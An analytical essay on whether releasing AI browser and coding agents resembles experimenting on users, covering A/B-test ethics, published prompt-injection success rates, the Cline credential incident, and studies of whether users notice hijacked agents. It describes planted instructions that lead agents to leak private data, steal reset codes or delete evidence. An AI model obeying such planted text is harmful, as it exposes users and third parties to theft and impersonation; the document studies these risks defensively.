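Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, notes that academics who ran experiments on social media users at a university would typically need informed consent and a review board's approval, while Facebook, OkCupid and the academics who worked with Facebook had neither. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, Grimmelmann concludes that the Common Rule should also cover corporate research on social media users. The reasons for regulating academics are to protect people's safety and dignity, share the burdens of research fairly, keep researchers' self-interest in check and preserve public trust. These reasons apply regardless of who employs the researcher. Facebook's failure to tell the minors in its sample or their parents, for example, is no less serious because the researcher works for a company.

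The comparison with academic research is persuasive for experiments like Facebook's, where a company runs the kind of study a psychology department would run. It is harder to apply to an agent release. Universities do not sell agents to millions of people, so there is no academic equivalent that review boards already regulate.

Grimmelmann's first reaction to the Facebook study, in 2014, was also that "the study itself is not the problem." He blamed "our astonishingly low standards" for Facebook and other companies that manipulate people. He argued that the experiment caused a scandal because it brought Facebook's ordinary conduct into academia, where people still expected better. He also conceded that strict rules for academics alone would drive such research into industry, where oversight is weaker.

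If that diagnosis is right, the remedy is to hold companies to a higher standard for what they do to people every day, whether or not they measure the results. For AI agents, that would mean rules about permissions, safeguards and warnings, which is close to what defenders of the launch view want.

### The A/B illusion

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of something and compares how the two groups behave. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) argues in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* that people are wrong to find such a test more suspicious than giving everyone one of the versions untested. She calls this mistake the "A/B illusion".

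The example in Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, is a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement. She suspects that a letter telling them what colleagues of their own age save would help. Nobody would object if she sent everyone the usual letter, or if she sent everyone the new one on a hunch. If she sends half of them each letter to see which works, people complain that she is experimenting on her staff. Yet each employee gets a letter that she was free to send, and only the test shows whether the new one helps or does harm. The argument can be set out in steps:

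1. It is acceptable to give everyone A without testing it.
2. It is acceptable to give everyone B without testing it.
3. In the test, each person gets either A or B, and so nobody gets anything unacceptable.
4. The test also produces knowledge that can benefit the people in it.
5. The test is therefore at least as acceptable as giving everyone A or giving everyone B.

Meyer limits the argument to cases where the risk is low, the test concerns how the company's own practice affects the people subject to it, and asking for consent would spoil the result rather than just be inconvenient. Meyer does not use the argument to attack oversight, and has said that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought a board's review voluntarily and told users afterwards.

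The argument has some force as a defence of Facebook. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives or friends' gloomy posts lowered their mood, and Facebook was in the best position to settle the question. Meyer thinks it would have been worse for the company to ignore the signs of harm. But the argument needs both versions to be acceptable, and Grimmelmann denies that Facebook could respect its users' autonomy while hiding posts because of their emotional content. OkCupid's experiment plainly fails this requirement, because the site could not decently have told all its bad matches that they were good ones.

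### Whether people really dislike experiments

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people make this mistake. In 16 studies, 5,873 participants read short stories about a decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Each participant read about only one decision, either to adopt policy A, to adopt policy B, or to run an experiment comparing them. The researchers chose policies that people generally found acceptable, and no story mentioned consent.

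The first study described a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. On average, participants rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges 3.93 and putting them on posters 4.35, but they rated an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other only 2.74. The researchers found smaller differences in six of seven other areas, including self-driving cars and poverty relief, but no difference for basic income. Clinicians at an American health system disliked the experiments about as much as the public did.

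Participants also explained their ratings, and the researchers classified the comments from four of the studies. Among those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people in it, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. About a quarter of those who read about an experiment complained that the decision-maker was treating people as guinea pigs or otherwise experimenting on them. Only one of the 791 people who read about an untested policy made a similar complaint, although the policy involved just as much uncertainty.

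Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, suggest instead that people who don't dislike experiments may still object to one because they object to an option it includes. Suppose a host serves a dessert that contains either milk or peanuts. If 30% of the guests cannot have milk and a different 30% cannot have peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30% of them, but a random choice between the two is a problem for 60%. Meyer's average ratings could not rule out this explanation, because each participant had rated only one decision.

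The published figures fit this explanation fairly well. In the self-driving car scenario, 11.5% of participants objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the experiment. In all seven scenarios from that group of studies, the share who objected to the experiment was at most about a third of a percentage point above the sum of the shares who objected to each policy.

Adding the shares assumes that nobody objects to both policies. To avoid that assumption, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both policies, estimated how strongly the two ratings were correlated, and paired the original participants' ratings to match that correlation. The lower-rated policy in each pair averaged 3.44 and the experiment averaged 3.48, so there was no sign of aversion to experiments. Meyer and colleagues disputed that this corrected an error in their analysis.

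The re-analysis did not cover the hospital scenario or another about blood-pressure drugs, and Dietvorst and colleagues object to the design of both. In the hospital experiment, the director knows of two ways to save lives and withholds one from each patient for no stated reason, so a reader may reasonably object to the withholding without objecting to experiments in general.

Later results are mixed. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) describes a 2020 follow-up in which Meyer's group reported that people often rate an experiment below the policies it compares, even when they approve of both. Mažar and two colleagues then repeated one of the original studies exactly and ran six variations on it. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) points out that the aversion did appear in the exact repetition.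 It mostly did not appear in the variations, but it is hard to tell why because they changed many things at once, such as asking people to rate several hospitals on six measures each.

The evidence suggests that some people do rate experiments lower just because they are experiments, though how many depends heavily on the scenario. This evidence is only about attitudes, so Meyer's five steps could be sound even if nobody had the illusion. The researchers also deliberately chose unobjectionable policies, so their results are weak evidence of what people would think of a test in which either version might let a criminal into their email.

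When researchers described various uses of Facebook data to American users, the users' comfort depended on who was doing the research, what kind of content it used, what it was for and whether users knew about it. A company that tells people it is studying them therefore addresses only one of these concerns.

### An agent release beside the three experiments

Five features separate these cases from the release of an agent such as ChatGPT agent or Claude for Chrome.

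| Feature | Facebook | OkCupid | Zurich | Agent release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes, by user ID | Not described | Yes, among kinds of AI reply | Usually none; customers choose the agent |
| Deception | Silence about hidden posts | False match scores | Invented people | Public warnings, but no details of unfixed flaws |
| Purpose | Knowledge about emotions, and some interest in the product | Checking its own formula | Knowledge about persuasion | Sales, and improving the agent |
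| Who causes the harm | Facebook | OkCupid | The researchers | An attacker, using access that the maker and user provided |
| Ability to refuse | None, because users did not know | None | None | Users can refuse; people who write to them mostly cannot |

The agent release looks less deceptive than the experiments, and its users had more opportunity to refuse. Altman told people that ChatGPT agent was experimental, whereas Facebook's users learned about its experiment two years later from a journal. Much of the anger in 2014 and 2025 was about secrecy, and a company that openly warns its customers does not deserve that criticism. But the people who write to those customers get no warning. Facebook's experiment also affected a few third parties, the friends whose posts it hid, but the effect on them was little more than losing some readers for a week.

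A release has no randomly assigned control group, but that is a weak reason to exempt it from the special justification an experiment would need. In Meyer's terms, it makes the release an untested policy that a company gives to everyone, which Meyer thinks people are too ready to accept. It also makes the harm harder to measure. People who choose a browser agent probably differ from those who don't in how much they use the internet and how careful they are, so a company that compares the two groups' losses cannot easily tell how much harm the agent caused.

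The presence of an attacker makes releasing a flawed agent less objectionable in one way and more so in another. OkCupid itself lied to its users, while OpenAI does not write the malicious email and does not want anyone to. That makes a company's conduct less objectionable than if it had hijacked its own users to see what would happen. But Facebook could decide how many posts to hide and stop after a week. An agent's maker can limit what the agent is able to do, but within those limits a criminal decides how much harm to cause and when to stop. A researcher who gave up that much control over the harm to participants would ordinarily need stronger safeguards.

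### What Meyer's argument supports

Meyer's argument does support one demand on agent makers, that they measure what happens. If two companies sell the same agent with the same safeguards, but only the first counts hijackings and compares ways of preventing them, the first company's users face no more danger than the second's and will probably face less in future. Applying research duties only to the first company would reward the second for not measuring.

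Testing safeguards against each other can also reduce harm during the test itself. Suppose 10,000 users each face one attack, and safeguard A lets 3% of attacks through while safeguard B lets 1% through, but the company doesn't yet know which is better. If it guesses and gives everyone A, attacks succeed against about 300 users. If it gives each safeguard to half the users, attacks succeed against about 200, and the company can then give everyone B.

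However, the comparison leaves out the options of not releasing the agent and of releasing it without permission to send email. The test is better than giving everyone A, but this does not show that what the agent does justifies 200 hijackings. In the first two steps of the argument, Meyer assumes that A and B are each acceptable, which the critics dispute when both have a known hazard.

Meyer recognises this limit. The argument applies "as long as we permit" powerful people to make such choices for others, and Meyer says that sometimes we should not. If a practice is wrong in itself, such as skewing a news feed to swing an election, we should stop it rather than test how well it works. If an innovation is likely enough to cause serious harm, society may require trials in small groups first, as it does for drugs. Anthropic's pilot with 1,000 users resembles such a trial. But Meyer notes that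 people in drug trials almost always give informed consent, because the controls and monitoring require them to know they are in a trial. Meyer's reasoning therefore points towards requiring consent when a product is risky enough.

The usual excuse for skipping consent, that people behave differently when they know about a test, is also weaker for AI agents. Employees who know their employer is testing two letters may save differently, which would ruin the comparison. Users who know they are testing an agent's safeguards may supervise it more closely, so the company would learn less about careless use, but criminals would keep sending the same malicious emails. A company could therefore tell its users about the test and still get useful answers to most questions about how often safeguards stop attacks.

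The A/B illusion would not justify withholding a safeguard from half of users if the company already knew it was better. For example, the company might have found in simulated attacks that a filter blocks most hidden instructions with little downside for users. Meyer and colleagues say that many ethicists would call a trial unethical if it gave some people a treatment already known to be worse than the standard care available outside it. Testing a safeguard on only some users would be easier to justify if its overall effect were uncertain. Frequent requests for confirmation, for example, might stop some attacks but also teach people to click "yes" without reading.

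Meyer adds that a company may owe users the results of a test if it ran the test without their consent, exposed them to any added risk and learned something important, but decided not to change its practice. Users could then decide whether to keep using the product. For example, an agent maker might find that automatic approval leads to more hijackings than step-by-step approval, but keep automatic approval as the default because customers prefer it. It would at least have to tell them how many more hijackings it found.

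## Whether the risk to users is minimal

Meyer defends corporate experiments only where the risk is low, and an IRB may waive consent only if, among other things, the risk is minimal. To rely on either for an AI agent, a company has to show that hijacking is no more likely or harmful than the ordinary risks of daily life. An IRB would count only the risk that the research adds, but the total risk matters when deciding how much warning or outside scrutiny an agent needs.

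### Whose daily life

The regulation does not specify whose daily life is the standard. When HHS issued its version in 1981, it said it meant the daily lives of the people in the study. In 2001, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, recommended that boards use the daily life of the general population instead. The separate federal rules on research with prisoners refer to "healthy persons".

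The choice matters because criminals do not attack everyone equally. If risk is measured against each user's own life, a company could expose a finance officer who receives forged invoices every week to far more hijacking than other people and still call the risk minimal. Critics object that this reading lets researchers impose more danger on people because they are already in danger. The general-population reading avoids that result, but under it a pensioner who has never banked online could go from almost no risk of online theft to the national average, and the added risk would still count as minimal. A cautious board could require that a release's risk be minimal on both readings.

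The definition of minimal risk covers the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, so low average harm is not enough. If an agent seldom fails but a failure can empty a savings account, the chance of that loss should be compared with how often people lose their savings in ordinary life. Minor harms, such as an afternoon lost to a computer problem, should be compared separately.

### Phishing, or a human assistant

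Phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone with a fake message, is the everyday counterpart to prompt injection, and it is common. The FBI received about 193,000 complaints of phishing and related impersonation in 2024, or roughly one for every 1,800 people in the United States. Many victims never complain, and some who complain have lost nothing, so the figure is only a rough guide.

An agent may add to the older risk instead of replacing it. Someone who turns on an agent still receives phishing emails, and now the agent can be fooled too. But the agent might also protect its user by ignoring scams that a tired person would fall for. To find out which effect is larger, a company that uses this comparison would have to measure the total losses of similar people with and without an agent.

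Hiring a human assistant is closer in another respect, because the employer hands over access and authority in exchange for help. Criminals trick assistants into paying false invoices, but most people have never had an assistant, so this risk is hardly part of the general population's daily life. Human assistants also fail separately, because a message that deceives one may look absurd to another. With AI agents, Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it.

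Phishing is therefore the better guide to how often harm should be allowed to happen, and the assistant to how severe it can be once someone else has access.

### What the companies have measured

The usual measure of an agent's weakness is its attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make it do what the attacker wants. Anthropic has published more of these figures than its competitors. After Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, VentureBeat compared what four companies disclosed. Anthropic tested tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how the rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, Meta used one benchmark of 97 tasks, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3.

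The series below therefore relies heavily on Anthropic. The first row comes from its announcement of the Chrome pilot, and the second from its account of the extension three months later. The next two come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat. The July figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the August figure from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and the September figures from the Fable 5.1 card. Opus, Sonnet, Fable and Mythos are lines of Claude models. "Probes" scan incoming text for planted instructions. "Auto mode" adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

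| Date | Model or product | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack | Not stated | None; pilot's | 23.6%; 11.2% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker combining known techniques | 100 per environment | None; pilot's; improved | 8.0%; 7.6%; 1.4% of attacks |
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Benchmark of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan | 1; 10; 100 | Not stated | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% |
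| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical desktop | 1; 200 | None | 17.8%; 78.6% |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 browser scenarios | 10 per scenario | None; auto mode | 31.5%; 0.08% of attempts |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | The same | 10 per scenario | None; auto mode | 3.7%; 0% of attempts |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark, 28 scenarios | 1; 15 | None | 0.2%; 2.0% |
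| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 1; 15 | Whatever the public version has | 3.1%; 20.0% |
| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Known attacks on connectors | Single score | Not stated | 0.0% |
| Sept 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark, enlarged to 37 scenarios | 1; 15 | None specific to injection | 0.1%; 1.0% |
| Sept 2026 | Opus 5 | The same | 1; 15 | None specific to injection | 0.4%; 4.8% |
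| Sept 2026 | Opus 5 | Stronger automated attacker, 40 coding scenarios | 200 per scenario | None; probes | 90.9%; 18.2% of attempts |

Agents have become harder to hijack. The best evidence comes from comparing rows that report the same test. In the browser scenarios, Opus 5 without safeguards was hijacked about an eighth as often as Opus 4.8. In the November 2025 test, the pilot's safeguards barely reduced how often Opus 4.5 was hijacked, while the improved safeguards reduced it by more than four-fifths.

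But the last column can't be read as a single downward trend, because each rate depends on the test and the safeguards as well as the model. Between July and September, the chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the model had not changed. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its benchmark, and Anthropic had begun testing with filters that pass some requests to an older model.

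Accurate test results for GPT-5.6 Sol could be used either to reassure users or to alarm them, depending on the test. The model resisted essentially every known attack on connectors in OpenAI's August test, and nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20% of the time with 15. OpenAI updated the model between some of these tests, which may account for a little of the difference.

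OpenAI's launch summary for its next model, *Safety overview* (2026), gives no rate. It calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol", which gives users the direction of change but not the size of the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released another model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September rates describe models it has already superseded. The new model's system card also has a section on prompt injection, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

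### How zero and 2% can both be true

The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero in the system card's table. The card also reports a 2.0% chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The two results are compatible because Anthropic and Gray Swan measured different things.

The zero is for browsing with auto mode on, while the 2.0% is for coding, tool use and operating a desktop with no added safeguards. When Anthropic turned auto mode off in the browser test, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic never runs the product entirely without safeguards, so the zero is closer to what customers experience when they browse with auto mode on. Customers who don't use auto mode still have probes, but Anthropic did not test browsing with probes but without auto mode.

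The two figures also measure different things. The browser rate is the share of all attempts that worked, while the benchmark rate is the chance that at least one attempt in a series works. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same formula as for a rare failure among many users. For Opus 5, with *p* at 0.2% and 15 attempts, this gives about 3%, a little above the measured 2.0%. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7% and 100 attempts, it gives over 99%, but Gray Swan measured 63%. The attempts are evidently not independent. Attacks succeed quickly in some situations and still fail after a hundred attempts in others, so an average rate overstates the danger to some users and understates it for others.

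Finding no vulnerable scenarios in the test does not show that none exist. If one browser scenario in 50 were vulnerable, a random set of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out a vulnerable share above about 2.3%, but only if the scenarios are a fair sample of the situations users get into. Anthropic chose scenarios with high-quality attacks that the agent was certain to see, so they are harder than ordinary browsing. However, a criminal would look for a situation where an attack works rather than pick one at random.

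The headline is broader than the result, which is that every attack in a strong, recent set failed against one company's browser agent when its strongest safeguards were on.

### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters an agent

A fixed test contains known attacks, and companies train models and filters on known attacks. The score can therefore rise without the agent becoming much safer against other attacks. Anthropic makes this point in its system cards, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues, which tested 12 published defences. In their original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

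The browser test partly shares this problem. According to the Fable 5.1 card, testers developed the test's attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on newer ones. If the July test worked the same way, its zero result came from attacks that were not designed to beat Opus 5 in auto mode.

Results from Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, show more clearly how much the success rate depends on the attacker. Shade learns by trial and error to exploit 40 coding scenarios, such as an agent reading a file that contains a planted instruction. In September's results, the existing version succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.9% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Probes reduced that to 18.2%, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario.

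Anthropic calls this a stress test with a "highly permissive threat model". Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker does not know how the victim has set up the agent and may be caught after repeated attempts. These differences are a fair reason not to treat 90.9% as a forecast, but they matter less for a mass-market product, because anyone can subscribe, build an inbox much like the victim's and practise there unseen. An attacker can also make one attempt on each of 200 people, which is harder to notice than 200 attempts on one person.

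The same tests showed that a safeguard against misuse by hackers had made the agent more vulnerable to attack, which a single attack success rate would not have revealed. Anthropic filters requests to Fable 5.1 and passes suspicious ones to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 handled itself. A customer who thought they were using the more robust model was using a weaker one for some tasks. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

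### Attacks outside the laboratory

These tests all start after the agent has encountered an attack. The risk to a user also depends on how often agents encounter attacks and how much the victim loses when one succeeds, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

The best public evidence on the first question comes from searches for planted instructions. In April 2026, Google's security researchers described a search of a large public archive of web pages. They found instructions aimed at AI systems on real sites, but many were jokes, attempts to get a business recommended, or requests that AI agents stay away. Some were malicious, and most of those were crude. The number of malicious ones rose by about a third between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive does not include private email or most social media, where an attacker can choose the victim, so the search is probably better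 evidence about careless browsing than about targeted theft. It also did not measure how often agents visit the pages it counted.

The public record contains fewer confirmed cases of harm than successful demonstrations. The four research teams that compromised agents within ten days in July 2026 were demonstrating attacks and stole nothing from anyone. In February 2026, however, somebody used stolen credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding tool. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had disclosed that a bug report with a specially written title could hijack the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, and so expose the credentials for publishing new versions. Developers downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times before Cline's maintainers withdrew it. It installed another AI agent without permission. That agent was a legitimate program,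 so the damage was slight, but the attacker could as easily have installed something that stole passwords.

These findings suggest that attacks on ordinary users are real and, at least in early 2026, mostly unskilled, but they do not show that losses are small. A person who finds a forged email in their sent folder may blame a stolen password, and a bank that records a fraudulent payment may not ask whether an agent made it. The company that runs the agent has logs that could connect such incidents to attacks on the agent. It could publish how many sessions its filters flag, how many of those it confirms as attacks, and how many users report a loss, without helping attackers get past the filters.

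### A worked example with invented figures

The number of hijackings to expect in a month is

users × sessions per user × share of sessions that meet an attack × share of attacks that succeed

All the figures in this example are invented. An agent has 10 million users who each run 20 sessions a month, for a total of 200 million sessions. Attacks occur in one session in 100,000, or 2,000 sessions a month. If 1% of the attacks succeed, attackers hijack 20 sessions a month. The average user's chance of having a session hijacked is then one in 500,000 a month, or about one in 42,000 a year.

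Since the four inputs are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the result in proportion:

| Change to the invented figures | Hijacked sessions a month |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Any one input ten times higher | 200 |
| Any one input ten times lower | 2 |
| Encounters and success rate both ten times higher | 2,000 |
| Encounters and success rate both ten times lower | 0.2, or one every five months |

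The company knows how many users it has and how often they run the agent. How often users encounter attacks and how often those attacks succeed are both uncertain, so the estimate ranges from one hijacking every five months to 2,000 a month. Most of the published research is about the success rate. There is far less public evidence on how often users encounter attacks, although a tenfold error in either rate would change the estimate equally.

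Suppose that of the 20 people whose agents are hijacked in a month, 15 lose nothing they can't fix in an hour, four lose $500 each and one loses $50,000. The total is $52,000, or about half a cent for each of the 10 million users. Hardly anyone would refuse a useful service over half a cent a month, and the average would still be only about five cents if losses were ten times larger. But one person a month loses what may be their life savings, and the average is almost irrelevant to whether that person should have been warned or whether the maker could have stopped the agent from moving $50,000.

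The risk is also uneven across users. Suppose a business owner runs the agent 200 times a month on an inbox whose address is public, and one session in 1,000 meets an attack. If 1% of attacks still succeed, the owner's chance of a hijacking is one in 500 a month, a thousand times the average, and roughly one in 42 a year. Compared with the FBI's one phishing complaint a year for every 1,800 people, the average user's risk looks minimal, but the owner's clearly does not. The owner's risk might still count as minimal under the reading that compares it with the risks the people exposed already face, if criminals already try to rob the business that often, but that would be a poor reason to add to the danger.

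Hijackings also might not occur at a steady 20 a month, because all users of one agent share the same weaknesses. A criminal who finds an email that works can send it to everybody, so the agent might go two years without a single hijacking and then suffer 500 in a weekend. The monthly average would still be about 20. Two quiet years therefore wouldn't prove that the risk is minimal.

### What the agent can reach

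Whether the risk is minimal depends more on what a hijacked agent could do than on which model it runs, so the same agent can pose minimal risk in one use but not in another.

*Logged-out browsing* comes closest to meeting the minimal-risk standard. An agent without access to accounts can still return a false answer, recommend a fraudulent shop or reveal what the user typed in the request. But the harm is usually similar in kind and size to that from the misleading search results people already see every day. The risk could therefore be minimal even if attacks succeeded fairly often, as long as the user doesn't give the agent secrets and checks its advice before spending much money on it.

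*Email* is different because an attacker who controls an inbox may be able to copy confidential messages, impersonate the owner, and reset passwords for the many services that send reset links by email. Much of this danger goes away if the agent can only draft replies and cannot send them or open links. An agent with standing permission to read and send email does not meet the standard on present evidence, because the worst outcomes are much more serious than a routine nuisance and nobody has shown how rare they are.

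For *payments*, the amount at stake can be limited in advance. If the user must approve each purchase after seeing the price and the recipient, or if the agent holds a card with $50 on it, a hijacking costs about as much as an ordinary shopping mistake. US federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges at $50, but it is unclear whether a charge counts as unauthorised when the customer's own agent made it. Bank transfers are harder to recover, so an agent that can make them without approval exposes its user to losses that people seldom face in daily life. A low rate of successful attacks would not by itself make that risk minimal.

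*Code* has both the most alarming test results and one of the clearest cases of real misuse. A coding agent that works in a sealed environment, with no passwords and no connection to live systems, can do little harm beyond wasting a programmer's time. If it has the credentials to publish software, as Cline's agent in effect had, a single planted sentence can affect thousands of computers. Professional programmers may take comparable risks whenever they install someone else's code, so the risk to them may count as minimal if the standard is the risk they face in their own working lives. That reasoning does not extend to an amateur who asked the agent to build a website and does not know which passwords are stored on the same machine.

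## Whether users, and the people around them, really consent

On current evidence, an agent with ongoing access to someone's email exposes them to more than minimal risk, so under research rules its maker would need their informed consent. Whether switching the agent on would count as informed consent depends on what the company told them, whether they understood it, whether they could have refused, and whether they can still withdraw.

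### What the makers disclose

Companies warn their users in plain language. Anthropic writes on its safety page for Claude in Chrome that "the risk is not zero", and explains that invisible text in an email could instruct Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for the product launched in July 2025, describes a restaurant search in which a malicious comment directs the agent to take a password reset code from Gmail, and warns that OpenAI's safeguards "don't eliminate all risks". OpenAI has since retired that product, and its warning for one of the replacements, in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, is shorter. It tells users that safeguards "do not eliminate every risk", so they should review sensitive steps and important results.

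Neither OpenAI page gives a failure rate. A ChatGPT agent user who followed the link to the system card could have learned that the model resisted only 67% of one kind of test attack, which required it to fetch private data and then leak it. OpenAI ran this test without the product's other safeguards, so the figure overstates the danger to customers, but they would have learned more from it than from the phrase "not all risks".

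Anthropic published an attack success rate when it announced its 2025 pilot, and its safety page now puts the rate below 0.08%. The page doesn't give enough context for that figure, which seems to be the July 2026 result for Opus 4.8 with automatic checks switched on. The same model failed far more often without safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which "nothing checks its actions automatically". Someone who reads the safety page and then selects this mode may think the 0.08% applies to them.

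Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), written for people trying out agents in Windows, recommends that they "understand the security implications of enabling an agent on your computer". PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* objects that typical users cannot judge the risk and that Microsoft is in effect shifting responsibility onto them. The objection is fair, because Microsoft names the dangers, including stolen data and malware, but does not tell users how likely they are.

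In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some features that use the network carry risks the industry has not fully addressed, but argues that some users may be comfortable with those risks and should be able to decide for themselves. It labels these features "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove the label once safeguards have improved enough. The label helps people compare features, but they cannot tell from it whether the chance of harm is one in a hundred or one in a million.

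ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode disables live web access, connectors and the agent itself. OpenAI says most users do not need it. Willison infers from its existence that the default settings do not robustly protect people against a determined attempt to steal their data. The Common Rule requires researchers to describe the alternatives to taking part. Lockdown Mode is one such alternative, but anyone who chooses it gives up the agent.

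Of the items on the Common Rule's list, the companies cover foreseeable risks best and purpose and compensation worst. Microsoft comes closest to stating a research purpose, since it says the preview is for gathering feedback and learning from it. Anthropic asks users to help it improve by reporting problems, but does not present their use of the product as a study. None of the companies says on these pages what it would do for a user who lost money.

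### Whether users understand the warnings

Warnings achieve little if nobody reads them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. These findings are strong evidence against relying on terms of service, but weaker evidence against a short warning on the screen where the user turns the agent on.

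In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied people while they used an agent. They recruited 303 participants online, nearly nine in ten with a degree, and gave each three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate. An agent helped with each task, and the researchers had arranged for it to be compromised. In the email task, for example, a planted message made the agent send private information and then delete the evidence. The participants did not know the study was about security.

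Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a disclaimer at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious. Li and colleagues then asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By that measure, 8.6% of people noticed with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. The overall rate was 14.1%, although the abstract gives the 8.6% as though it covered everyone. Far fewer people could explain what had gone wrong. Li and colleagues report 2.7%, in one place for all users and in another for the disclaimer group.

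Most participants noticed no attack, but the overall detection rate is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of group sizes. The text describes three groups of about 100, while the tables list 183, 60 and 60. The 14.1% follows from the tables, and equal groups would give nearly 18%. The researchers also class 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. This figure is higher presumably because each person had three chances to notice one.

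The study by Li and colleagues is evidence about whether users can detect an attack, but valid consent does not require that ability. A patient can agree to an operation without being able to spot a surgeon's mistake. Li and colleagues did not explain prompt injection to people in advance and then test whether they understood it or would have accepted the risk. They also chose attacks that worked almost every time, so the study does not show how often a user will face a hijacked agent.

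The study does raise doubts about one common reason for accepting the risk, which is that users expect to notice an attack. Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could identify problems with an AI system, but they noticed attacks no more often than the others (8.0% against 8.9%). Anthropic encourages similar confidence on its safety page by telling users to stop a task if Claude opens unexpected websites or raises unrelated topics. Someone who turns on an agent because they expect to catch a hijacking in time has misjudged the risk. A company could correct this mistake in one sentence, by telling users that most people who faced such attacks in an experiment noticed nothing wrong.

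People may not notice that sentence, since only 24% of users in the study noticed the opening disclaimer. Participants who saw the more prominent warnings and still missed the attack often came away trusting agents more. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

### How carefully people approve an agent's requests

Companies also rely on approval prompts, which improve on a general warning because each one concerns a particular action, such as sending this email to this person. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent sought confirmation before 91% of the actions that called for it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It did so before 99.9% of high-stakes messages and before every financial transaction. These tests covered the agent's own mistakes, and the rates may be lower under attack because an attacker would try to avoid the prompt.

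A permission prompt protects people only if they read it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it, and that only 3% of those surveyed could answer three questions about what permissions meant. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests were presumably legitimate and a careful user might have approved as many. Testing whether users check requests would require planting bad ones among the good and counting how many users refused them. But Anthropic cited approval fatigue as a reason for automating the decisions, so it evidently doubted that users were examining each request.

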